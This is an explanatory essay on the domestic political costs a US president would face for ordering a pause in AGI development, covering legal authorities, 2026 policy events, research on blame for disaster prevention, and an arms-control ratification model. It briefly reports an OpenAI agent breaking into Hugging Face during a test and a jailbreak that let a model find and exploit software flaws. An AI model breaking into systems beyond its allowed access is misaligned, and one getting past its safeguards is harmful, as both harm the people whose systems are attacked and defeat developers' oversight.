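# Domestic political costs for leaders who order a pause in a technology race

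## What a pause order is and who can punish a leader for it

A pause is a government-ordered halt or slowdown in work on a technology that rivals are also developing. A moratorium is a pause that a government announces as its policy, with or without a treaty, and can end unilaterally. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. In 2026 some members of the US Congress proposed a pause in advanced artificial intelligence. They are worried about systems at or beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions of AGI vary, so a government that wanted to stop short of it would have to limit something measurable instead, such as the amount of computing that goes into a system.

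The political cost of a decision is what a leader loses at home by making it: votes, support in Congress or the party, backing from the military, money, or the rest of the agenda. The question here is whether an elected leader, above all a US president, could order a pause in AGI development, keep it in force and survive politically. Whether the pause would be wise is a separate question, since a pause might be popular or end a presidency regardless of its merits.

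A leader who orders a pause can get more blame for a visible loss than credit for a disaster the pause prevented. This gap is the blame asymmetry. Suppose a president stops American companies from building new AI systems for a year, and in the eighth month a Chinese company releases something better than any American system. Voters can see the loss, and opponents can use it in advertisements. If the same pause kept an American company from building a system its engineers could not control, the president would have no disaster to point to.

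How much blame a leader takes for ordering a pause may depend on whether the leader is a hawk, a politician known for favouring confrontation and military strength, or a dove, one known for favouring cooperation and restraint. It also depends on how people talk about the technology. Race framing presents a policy choice mainly as a matter of winning or losing against a rival country. President Donald Trump gave a clear example when he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on September 14, 2026, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*.

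### Kinds of pause

Who gets angry about a pause, and when, depends partly on whether it is unilateral or reciprocal. A unilateral pause binds one country while the others carry on, so its leader faces the most obvious charge, that the country is falling behind. A reciprocal pause also binds the rival, which weakens that charge but lets critics say the rival is cheating. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to negotiate a reciprocal pause, MeriTalk reported.

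A leader can call a fixed-term pause a delay, and critics can wait it out, but any extension requires a new decision and probably a new fight. An open-ended pause has no end date, so each further month looks like the leader's own choice. A pause can also end when a condition is met. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a pause of this kind in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban systems that outperform humans across most intellectual tasks and temporarily halt work on some less powerful ones, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the temporary halt would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and would last until a federal safety and review process was running.

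A pause order can halt training, the long computation that produces an AI model from data, or release, which lets customers use the model. Customers notice a halt to release at once, but it does little about dangers inside the laboratory and little to slow the country in the race, because companies can still build stronger models privately. A halt to training takes nothing away from people who use today's models. Its effects appear months later, when the next American model fails to arrive and a rival's does, and the blame asymmetry affects this kind of pause most.

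Last, a president may be stopping the government's own project or someone else's. The government ran its own nuclear tests, but private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most advanced AI models, usually called frontier models. These companies have their own lawyers, shareholders and customers.

### What a US president can order

A president can stop a government-run project with little help, by sending an order down the chain of command. However, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's freedom to leave unspent the money Congress has appropriated. If the two sides want a treaty that commits both to pause, two thirds of the senators voting must approve it. Two leaders can avoid that vote by announcing matching moratoria, but either can then abandon the pause.

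Private laboratories are harder to pause, because no statute in force in early December 2026 plainly lets the president stop a company from training a model. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviews older laws that might be used. It identifies the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as the most promising, and concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

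The Trump administration has since tested the export controls. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that would let Fable 5 find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem minor and said other companies' models could do the same. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) recounts that Commerce lifted the controls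 on June 30, after two and a half weeks of negotiation, and published no standard for imposing or lifting them.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It is a narrow precedent for an AGI pause because the order concerned access to two finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. A broader order that kept foreign engineers away from unfinished models might slow training at a company that employs many of them, but it would be an indirect way to impose a pause. Maldonado also notes that a switch-off works fully only on models that a company hosts on its own machines. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the underlying files, and foreign models are mostly beyond American reach.

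Informal pressure has also worked. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing "without any explicit statutory authority". They contrast with Trump's executive order of June 2, which asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, as Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) reported, and expressly declined to authorize mandatory licensing of development or release. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* raises the same concern about unchecked power and adds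 that the First Amendment protects much of what people do in building and using AI. It also notes that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives a president broad authority to direct private industry for national defense. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the Act was written with steel mills and tank factories in mind and fits disputes over AI awkwardly. President Joe Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training runs, a much weaker demand than making them stop. According to Lawfare, the Act's latest extension ran to September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump nonetheless invoked part of it for oil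 production on October 22, so the administration evidently treats it as still available.

A president who stretched any of these laws would face a court challenge. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War without congressional approval. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that AI differs because steel did not threaten the state's existence and because the government could curb an AI company while leaving it in private hands. No court has ruled on that argument in a case about halting AI training, and a president who relied on it could lose publicly within weeks.

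Congress could settle the matter by statute, and several members have tried. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the largest systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Even if it passed, it would be a poor tool for an AGI pause, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, running on an unreleased model, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in a breach that began inside a test.

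In September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats. The Senate blocked the attempt, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. The Sanders–Casar bill, the one that would stop training by law, was also in committee.

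As of December 3, 2026, no government is publicly known to have ordered a general halt to frontier AI development. The closest is the June order on Anthropic. Anthropic itself announced the longest training delay as of that date. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would put off pre-training, the most expensive stage, of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research runs would continue. On December 3 the White House met with six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the accord's commitments, none of which is a halt. They are chiefly outside auditors by the end of the month and internal controls by the end of January.

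A president who pauses AI by an improvised order with a thin legal basis is alone politically responsible for the decision, whereas a statute would make several hundred legislators responsible too.

### Who can impose a cost

Voters have the least precise means of punishing a president. They can remove a first-term president, but they can punish a second-term one, who cannot be elected again, only through the party's other candidates. They also have to weigh every issue in the same vote. In the weeks before the congressional elections of November 3, 2026, for example, fuel prices threatened Trump's party for reasons unrelated to AI. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The law firm also says voters passed more than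 40 local measures to restrict data centers. Landes counts about 33 and attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These figures don't measure how the same people would treat a president who stopped AI research.

Congress can punish a president before the next election. It can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, refuse the president's other bills, or write into a spending law that no money may go to enforcing the pause. The threat to withhold money has force whenever funding is about to run out, as it was due to do on December 11, 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). In November, the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and promised many subpoenas. A president who wanted a pause by statute would probably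 still need votes from both parties, because most bills need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster.

The leader's own party can do damage even earlier, sometimes before the leader issues an order. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the idea met resistance from the technology industry and other parts of the White House, and the order that followed was voluntary. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has called slowing AI an "impossible endeavor". A party revolt can derail an American president's agenda and perhaps bring a primary challenge, but the president can remain in office. A prime minister may be forced out, since a parliamentary party can replace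 its leader between elections.

Military and intelligence chiefs can use their credibility against a leader who orders a pause. They can testify that the pause weakens the country, leak the same opinion, resign over it, or decline to vouch that they could catch a rival cheating. A president can dismiss them, but news coverage then centers on the dismissal. The Pentagon has a large stake in AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a 2026 memo that he wanted an "AI-first warfighting force", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The article also relays a *Washington Post* report that Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the Act to press the chip maker Nvidia into reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place.

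Industry can sue, lobby, pay for advertisements and give money to opponents. Falling share prices can also put pressure on a leader. Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to help bring Huang back while Huang's scandal was pulling the stock market down, which suggests how a White House might react if a training halt did the same. A halt would also affect public investors in Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19. But companies and their donors may not all oppose a pause. In September Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. A company that fears its competitors may welcome an order that binds them too.

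Voters can act against a leader only on election day, and they are poorly placed to judge a training run. Legislators, generals and executives are far fewer, but they can act immediately, and a pause needs the cooperation of some of them. They also supply much of what voters hear about whether the country is safer or falling behind. Maldonado notes that after the June order, American investors and executives were soon complaining that it had given Chinese developers time to catch up. No national election took place during the nineteen days the order lasted.

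## The case that a leader who pauses will be punished

The June export order ended too soon to show how voters would treat a president who held American AI back. A pause in AGI development would last far longer. On the most pessimistic view, voters, Congress and the president's own party would punish whoever ordered a pause, so a president who foresaw this would never order one. This view rests mainly on the blame asymmetry.

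### The harm that hawks expect

Many hawks would add that the punishment would be fair, because falling behind can harm a country. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by being first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or by publishing the free models that everyone else builds on. He thinks a slowdown would keep the United States from doing either. As evidence, he says that users downloaded Qwen, a free Chinese model, three billion times in six months, and that developing countries are quickly adopting Chinese AI, which gives China leverage over them.

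China gained its lead in free models without any American pause, so the download figure can't show what a pause would do. It does suggest that lost market share may be hard to recover, since a company that has built its products on one model has reasons to stay with it. The military worry is more serious. If AGI gave its first owner a large advantage in cyberattack or weapons design, a rival that built it first during an American pause might keep that advantage long after the pause ended.

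Whether a rival would use a pause in this way is partly a historical question. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) reviews a century of arms agreements and concludes that America's adversaries pursue their own goals "with minimal regard for U.S. (in)actions". In 1972 the United States accepted a treaty limiting missile defenses, and Moscow then built a much larger and more lethal nuclear force. In the 1990s the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and put off modernizing its arsenal, and China later began a major buildup. The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961 also fits this pattern.

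Dodge argues against arms control as Washington practices it, but the record is more mixed than she allows. The 1972 agreements capped missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and the United States also added thousands of warheads over the following decade. Neither Russia nor China announced a nuclear explosion between 1997 and 2025, although American officials accused both of small secret tests. Still, if even one rival keeps going while the United States holds back, the hawks' charge that the country is falling behind will be true.

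Sensible voters might punish a president whose pause let China get ahead. Political scientists have long disagreed about why incumbents lose votes after events they did not cause, such as floods. Some take it as proof that voters assign blame badly, but *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) offers another explanation: a shock lets voters learn something new about the incumbent, and that alone can change how sensible people vote. Voters would learn more about a president from a Chinese breakthrough during an American pause than from a flood, because the president chose the pause. They would also want to know what the pause had prevented, but they would have no way of finding out.

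### Early blame and missing credit

Investors and engineers lose something on the day a leader announces a pause. The public can trace every later loss to the leader who signed the order, but nobody can see the benefit or say when it occurred.

By contrast, if a president declined to intervene and a company's system then caused a catastrophe, the president would share the blame with dozens of other people. Investigators could also blame the engineers, the company's directors, Congress for passing no law, and earlier presidents for leaving no agency in charge.

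In his classic paper *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep politically dangerous questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the decision to someone else, or wait to support a policy until it is popular.

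A president worried about AI could respond in ways that carry less political risk than ordering a pause. In September 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied to Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown by telling companies that feared their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Whatever Sacks intended, a government that took his position would leave both the decision and the blame with the companies.

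Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, notes that recent findings show no systematic electoral punishment of governments that cut welfare benefits, although scholars had assumed there would be. A politician's fear of blame is therefore poor evidence of how much blame would follow. The findings don't refute Weaver's account of blame avoidance, because governments that expected severe punishment may have left benefits alone or hidden the cuts.

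Negativity bias could even help a president who wanted a pause, because Weaver's account of it includes potential losses, and a catastrophe is a potential loss. But it is hard to get voters to feel a catastrophe as a loss before it happens.

### What voters rewarded in disaster policy

Floods and hurricanes provide some of the best evidence on whether leaders get credit for prevention, because the federal government spends money both before and after disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each vote. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defenses and earthquake planning.

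They then estimated whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide shifts in each election, so a county's usual loyalties or a national boom could not produce the result. They also controlled for disaster damage and the party's previous share of the vote.

When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero and too small to distinguish from zero.

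Yet preparedness spending prevented far more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on preparedness over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. The extra 1 percent cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Including the damage prevented in later years, with a 4 percent interest rate and defenses wearing out at 6 percent a year, raised the figure to about $15. The next project might return less than this average, since governments presumably start with the most urgent ones. Despite these returns, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

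These results support half of the blame asymmetry, since voters gave no credit for prevention but did not punish it either. For the other half, Healy and Malhotra cite earlier studies in which military deaths hurt incumbents' chances of reelection. Those cases are closer to a president losing a race during a pause, because voters can connect the loss to a presidential decision. Healy and Malhotra's own estimates show no statistically significant effect of disaster damage on the vote, although other studies they cite found that voters punished incumbents after droughts and floods.

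Healy and Malhotra also tested several reasons why preparedness might go unrewarded. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term earned no more votes than the rest, so the reason doesn't seem to be that the benefits arrive under the next president, who gets the credit. Large projects did no better either, so the reason doesn't seem to be that voters overlook small ones. Relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. That is discouraging for an AI pause, which would protect everyone but give no one a direct payment.

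They also raised the possibility that nobody can observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation. Of their explanations, this one most resembles the problem with an AI pause, but they report no direct test of it.

Prevention can become visible, however. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, which brought local businesses and leaders into the planning. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percent higher in Project Impact counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. They also point to airport security, a highly visible kind of prevention on which the government spent heavily after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

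### How sensible voters can punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019) showed in *Preventing Prevention* that the same pattern can arise among rational voters. In their model of elections, prevention costs money now and brings benefits over time, and voters do not know politicians' motives. Voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, yet they reelect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

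An invented example (not Gailmard and Patty's own) shows how hidden motives can produce this seemingly paradoxical result. Suppose 20 percent of politicians secretly profit from contracts for flood defenses and the other 80 percent are honest. The danger of flooding is high in one term out of five, and only the incumbent knows when. Honest politicians want to build large defenses only when the danger is high, while corrupt ones want to build them every term.

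Now a voter sees large defenses going up. Out of every 100 politicians, all 20 corrupt ones and a fifth of the 80 honest ones, or 16, would be building them. So 20 of the 36 builders, or about 56 percent, are corrupt. A randomly chosen challenger has only a 20 percent chance of being corrupt, so the voter is better off replacing the incumbent.

An honest incumbent who wants another term can work this out too, and so builds little even when the danger is high. Large defenses then look still more suspicious, because the only politicians with much reason to risk building them are those who profit from the contracts. The voter knows that the town lacks protection but keeps an incumbent who builds little, because any challenger would have the same incentives.

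Some experimental evidence supports the suspicion that drives this example. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes research in which voters were less willing to spend on disaster prevention when policymakers seemed likely to benefit from it. Gailmard and Patty's result also helps explain why election data might show no punishment. If politicians expect voters to punish heavy spending on prevention, few will try it, and researchers will have few cases to observe.

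People could suspect the motives behind an AI pause. Sacks said that Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", an attempt by a leading company to get rules that would hold back newer competitors. A president who adopted the proposal would invite the same accusation. Voters might also suspect that a dovish president wanted restraint for its own sake. The president would probably have seen secret test results and intelligence reports, so voters would have to judge the danger partly by how much they trusted the president. Publishing the evidence would help if voters, or people they trusted, could understand it.

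Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, model incumbents who neglect costly policies with later returns because they want to look competent before the election. The model assumes that voters can't observe the policy choice itself, so it fits a government that quietly neglects AI safety better than one that publicly orders a pause.

### Evidence that voters want prevention

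*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges this pessimism most directly. It points out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes but never asked people what they wanted. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent said the government should put disaster prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent said the reverse. Prevention kept its lead after respondents considered arguments for relief, and most Trump voters and people with little trust in government also preferred it. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

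Gilens and colleagues also asked respondents to judge an imaginary governor running for reelection. In some versions the governor had increased spending on prevention or relief, and had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for it. In others the governor had refused to spend more because it would require those tax increases and cuts. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely vote for" the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more prevention spending and by 1.5 points with more relief spending.

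People may be more generous in a survey than in a voting booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums on natural disaster prevention that state legislatures put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of general-election referendums that legislatures put on the ballot on any subject over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed recent disasters, when support was probably at its highest.

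The two sets of findings can both be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Every respondent in the survey about the governor read about the prevention spending. Outside a survey, a levee that holds gets little news coverage, and officials may not advertise their work if they think nobody cares. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief than preparedness.

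Everyone would hear about a presidential order to stop training AI models, so a pause would not suffer from the obscurity that seems to have hurt flood defenses. But a president would have a harder time than the imaginary governor, because no opponent accused the governor of letting a rival win, and Americans already know what a flood can do. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project is bipartisan and officials explain that it is needed to avoid catastrophic losses. A president could explain a pause, but would have much more trouble making it bipartisan, and critics would call the lost progress a waste.

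### When a pause would pay the leader

A worked example shows how strongly a leader's incentives depend on these reactions. The numbers are illustrative and measure political damage in arbitrary units. Suppose a pause brings 10 units of immediate blame and a 30 percent chance of visibly losing the race, which would add another 40. The expected damage from pausing is 10 plus 30 percent of 40, or 22. Continuing does the leader no damage unless there is a catastrophe, which would do 100 units. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected damage from continuing is 100p.

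Suppose also that the pause removes the danger completely but earns the leader no credit. The leader is then better off pausing only if p is above 22 percent. A president who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, a far higher risk than airline passengers would accept, would expect to lose 5 units by continuing and 22 by pausing.

| Change to the example | Political cost of the pause | Chance of catastrophe above which pausing pays |
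|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 + 30% of 40 = 22 | 22% |
| The chance of visibly losing falls to 5% | 10 + 5% of 40 = 12 | 12% |
| The blame for losing halves | 10 + 30% of 20 = 16 | 16% |
| Both of these happen | 10 + 5% of 20 = 11 | 11% |

A reciprocal pause might bring the chance of losing down to 5 percent, if the rival kept to it. Halving the blame might take the support of respected hawks, or evidence that persuaded the public. Neither would reduce the 10 units of immediate blame, so the threshold can't fall below 10 percent unless the immediate blame also falls or the leader gets some credit.

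If voters gave the leader 10 units of credit for acting responsibly, as the imaginary governor's experience suggests they might, the threshold in the original case would fall from 22 to 12 percent. The threshold would also fall if the country might lose the race even without pausing. If the chance of that were 10 percent, and losing still brought 40 units of blame, continuing would carry 4 units of expected blame and the threshold would fall from 22 to 18 percent.

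Other changes make a pause less attractive. The threshold would double to 44 percent if a pause removed only half of the danger, or if half of the expected catastrophes struck after the president had left office and escaped blame. A president who cared only about elections would ignore the worst outcome, a catastrophe with no survivors, because nobody would be left to vote. If every possible catastrophe were of that kind, no value of p would make a pause worthwhile for that president.

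Presidents care about more than elections. They and their families would die in such a catastrophe too, and most presidents want historians to think well of them. So the example describes the pressure that elections put on a leader, but it cannot be used to predict what a frightened president would do. It also treats the political costs as fixed, though much of politics consists of trying to change them.

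### The comparison New Zealand had

Voters could see successful prevention unusually clearly during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, closed the country's borders to most travelers and ordered a strict national lockdown. The hardships were immediate, and voters knew she had imposed them. By the election on October 17, the country had recorded 25 deaths from COVID-19, while the United States had recorded more than 200,000. Ardern's Labour Party won about 50 percent of the vote, up from 37 percent in 2017, and became the first party to win a majority alone since New Zealand adopted proportional representation in 1996.

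New Zealand's election during the COVID-19 pandemic is strong evidence against the view that voters never reward a disaster avoided. New Zealanders could see on the news every night what the same virus was doing in countries that had acted later or less strictly. The benefits also arrived within weeks, well before the election.

The comparison with other countries may not fully explain Ardern's victory. Many leaders became more popular in the first months of the pandemic, including Giuseppe Conte in Italy and Boris Johnson in Britain, where far more people were dying. Voters often rally to a government in a crisis, whatever its results. Their gratitude also didn't last. In 2023, after Ardern resigned and with the cost of living a major concern, Labour fell to about 27 percent of the vote and lost power. Healy and Malhotra describe similar forgetfulness in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.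 In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees and other flood defenses among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern.

Voters could make a comparison of this kind after an AI pause only under narrow conditions. Before the American election, another country that had kept building advanced AI would have to suffer a disaster that American voters could connect to the technology. The disaster would also have to stay mostly inside that country. New Zealand could keep a virus out by closing its borders, but an AI system spreading across the internet, or a weapon designed with AI, could reach the United States whether or not American companies had paused.

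If a rival kept building without an accident, its new products, scientific results and weapons would hurt the president politically by showing Americans what they might have had. A reciprocal pause would prevent that comparison, but it would also remove the chance that an accident in the rival country would prove the president right.

A president could justify a pause partly by citing smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, which did damage that people could survive and investigate. These incidents would show that the danger was real but not that the pause had prevented anything, and opponents could answer that companies had contained them and learned from them.

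The government could also publish what testers had found in a partly trained model before the order stopped its training. That would be the closest the public could come to seeing the disaster avoided. But a partly trained model may not yet have the abilities that worried the president, and its developer could say that engineers would have fixed the faults before release.

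## The case that the cost is a price a leader can pay

People who can't judge the evidence for a pause may still be able to judge whoever vouches for it. According to an old saying in American politics, only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist, so few Americans thought he was soft when he visited Mao Zedong in 1972. Taken literally, the saying implies that doves should leave restraint to hawks.

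In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that doves can win approval for restraint too, but that a dovish president must make more concessions than a hawkish one to get an arms agreement approved. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium. If Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in the 1968 election, they write, he could also have gone to China, but "his ticket would have been more expensive." If they are right, a dove who wants restraint can negotiate over the extra concessions.

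### Why senators doubt a dove

The model has three politicians. The president proposes an arms treaty. The pivotal legislator is the senator whose vote decides whether it gets a two-thirds majority. The endorser is a senator who specializes in defense and knows as much about the rival as the president does. Such specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues.

The rival will either carry out its side of the treaty (the good state) or sign and then keep its weapons (the bad state). The president and the endorser know which state they are in, while the pivotal legislator can only estimate the odds. The president proposes a treaty, the endorser decides whether to back it, and then the legislator votes.

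All three want military strength and also want money for other things, but in different proportions. Kreps and colleagues write each politician's satisfaction as

U = (1 − m) + g·m/(m + mF)

Here m is the share of its resources the country puts into military effort, and mF is the rival's share. The remainder, 1 − m, goes to everything else. The fraction m/(m + mF) is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are contesting, such as influence over a region. The politician's concern for that share is g, which is higher for a more hawkish politician.

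A politician's ideal effort is the level at which a little more effort would lose them as much as it gained. Kreps and colleagues show in their mathematical appendix that this level is √(g·mF) − mF. Suppose both countries start at 0.25. A dove with g = 0.64 wants an effort of √0.16 − 0.25, or 0.15. A politician with g = 1 would stay at 0.25, and a hawk with g = 1.44 wants 0.35. Only the dove would cut effort without a deal.

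Now suppose the rival will sign a treaty only if both countries cut to 0.15. The formula gives these levels of satisfaction:

| Politician | Ideal effort against a rival at 0.25 | No treaty | Both countries cut | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.64) | 0.15 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Middle (g = 1) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.225 |
| Hawk (g = 1.44) | 0.35 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

The hawk, the middle politician and the dove all like the treaty if the rival keeps it. If the rival cheats, the hawk and the middle politician would rather have had no treaty, but the dove still comes out slightly ahead, because the dove wanted to spend less anyway. The Senate can therefore infer from a hawkish president's signature that the rival will probably comply. It can't infer this when a dovish president signs, because a dove would sign in either case. Doves face a credibility gap when they call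 restraint safe, since they might want it even when it isn't.

These numbers illustrate the formula but don't meet every condition of the full model. Kreps and colleagues also assume that politicians want to arm more when the rival does, which at these levels rules out anyone with a g of 1 or less. Under that assumption, only a country already making a greater effort than its rival can have a president dovish enough to cut alone.

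The credibility gap affects only quite dovish presidents. A moderate who knew that the rival would cheat would not want the cuts, so the Senate can trust a moderate's proposal. If the pivotal legislator approved every attractive treaty from a true dove, that would encourage the president to propose the same treaty even when the rival would cheat. To discourage this, the legislator has to reject some of these treaties, and because the Senate cannot tell whether the rival would cheat, some of the rejected treaties would have been safe.

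A dove can avoid that risk by proposing cuts shallow enough that even a hawkish endorser will support them when the rival is trustworthy. That endorsement then persuades everyone else. But a president who wants deeper cuts, or whose rival insists on them, needs another way to get the endorsement.

### Why a bought endorsement still carries information

The president can secure a senator's endorsement of a treaty with a side payment, which is something the senator values and the president would rather not give. Other senators have good reason to distrust a colleague who has just received a side payment, but Kreps and colleagues argue that they can learn from its size if they can see it, because an endorser demands more to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one.

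The hawk in the table can serve as the endorser. Suppose the hawk belongs to the opposition party and would get an extra 0.15 of satisfaction from the president's defeat. Rejecting the treaty is then worth 1.47 plus 0.15, or 1.62, to the hawk. A treaty that the rival keeps is worth 1.57, so a payment of 0.05 would win the hawk's support. A treaty that the rival breaks is worth only 1.39, so the hawk would want 0.23. A senator who sees a payment of about 0.05 can infer that the treaty is safe, and one who sees 0.23 should vote no.

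If a payment costs the president as much as it gives the hawk, the dove would also pay only in the good state, where the rival keeps the treaty. The treaty is then worth 0.10 to the dove, twice the price of the endorsement, but if the rival breaks it, it is worth only 0.02, far less than the endorsement's price of 0.23.

No real senator can know this exactly what a colleague would demand for an endorsement. The argument works only if other senators know roughly what the endorser wants, can see all the concessions the endorser received, and believe that the endorser would be ashamed or frightened to approve a dangerous treaty in return for little. It fails if the concessions are secret, or if the endorser wants a new factory back home so much that they would approve any treaty to get it.

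Leaders seeking endorsements for a treaty will probably offer defense spending more often than other favors, partly because an endorser has to argue that the whole package keeps the country safe. A new weapon in an area the treaty doesn't cover supports that argument, whereas an unrelated favor looks like a bribe and weakens it.

An honest president can also win over the endorser with a smaller offer than the pivotal legislator would require. The legislator doesn't know whether the rival is trustworthy, so the president would have to show that the treaty is safe by offering more than a president with a dangerous treaty would be willing to match. The endorser already knows, so the offer doesn't have to serve as proof.

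When a dovish president can choose how deep the cuts go, the best package in the model is the one that a politician halfway between the president and the endorser in hawkishness would choose. More dovish presidents make deeper cuts and larger payments. Some will find the payment too large and risk the vote without the endorsement.

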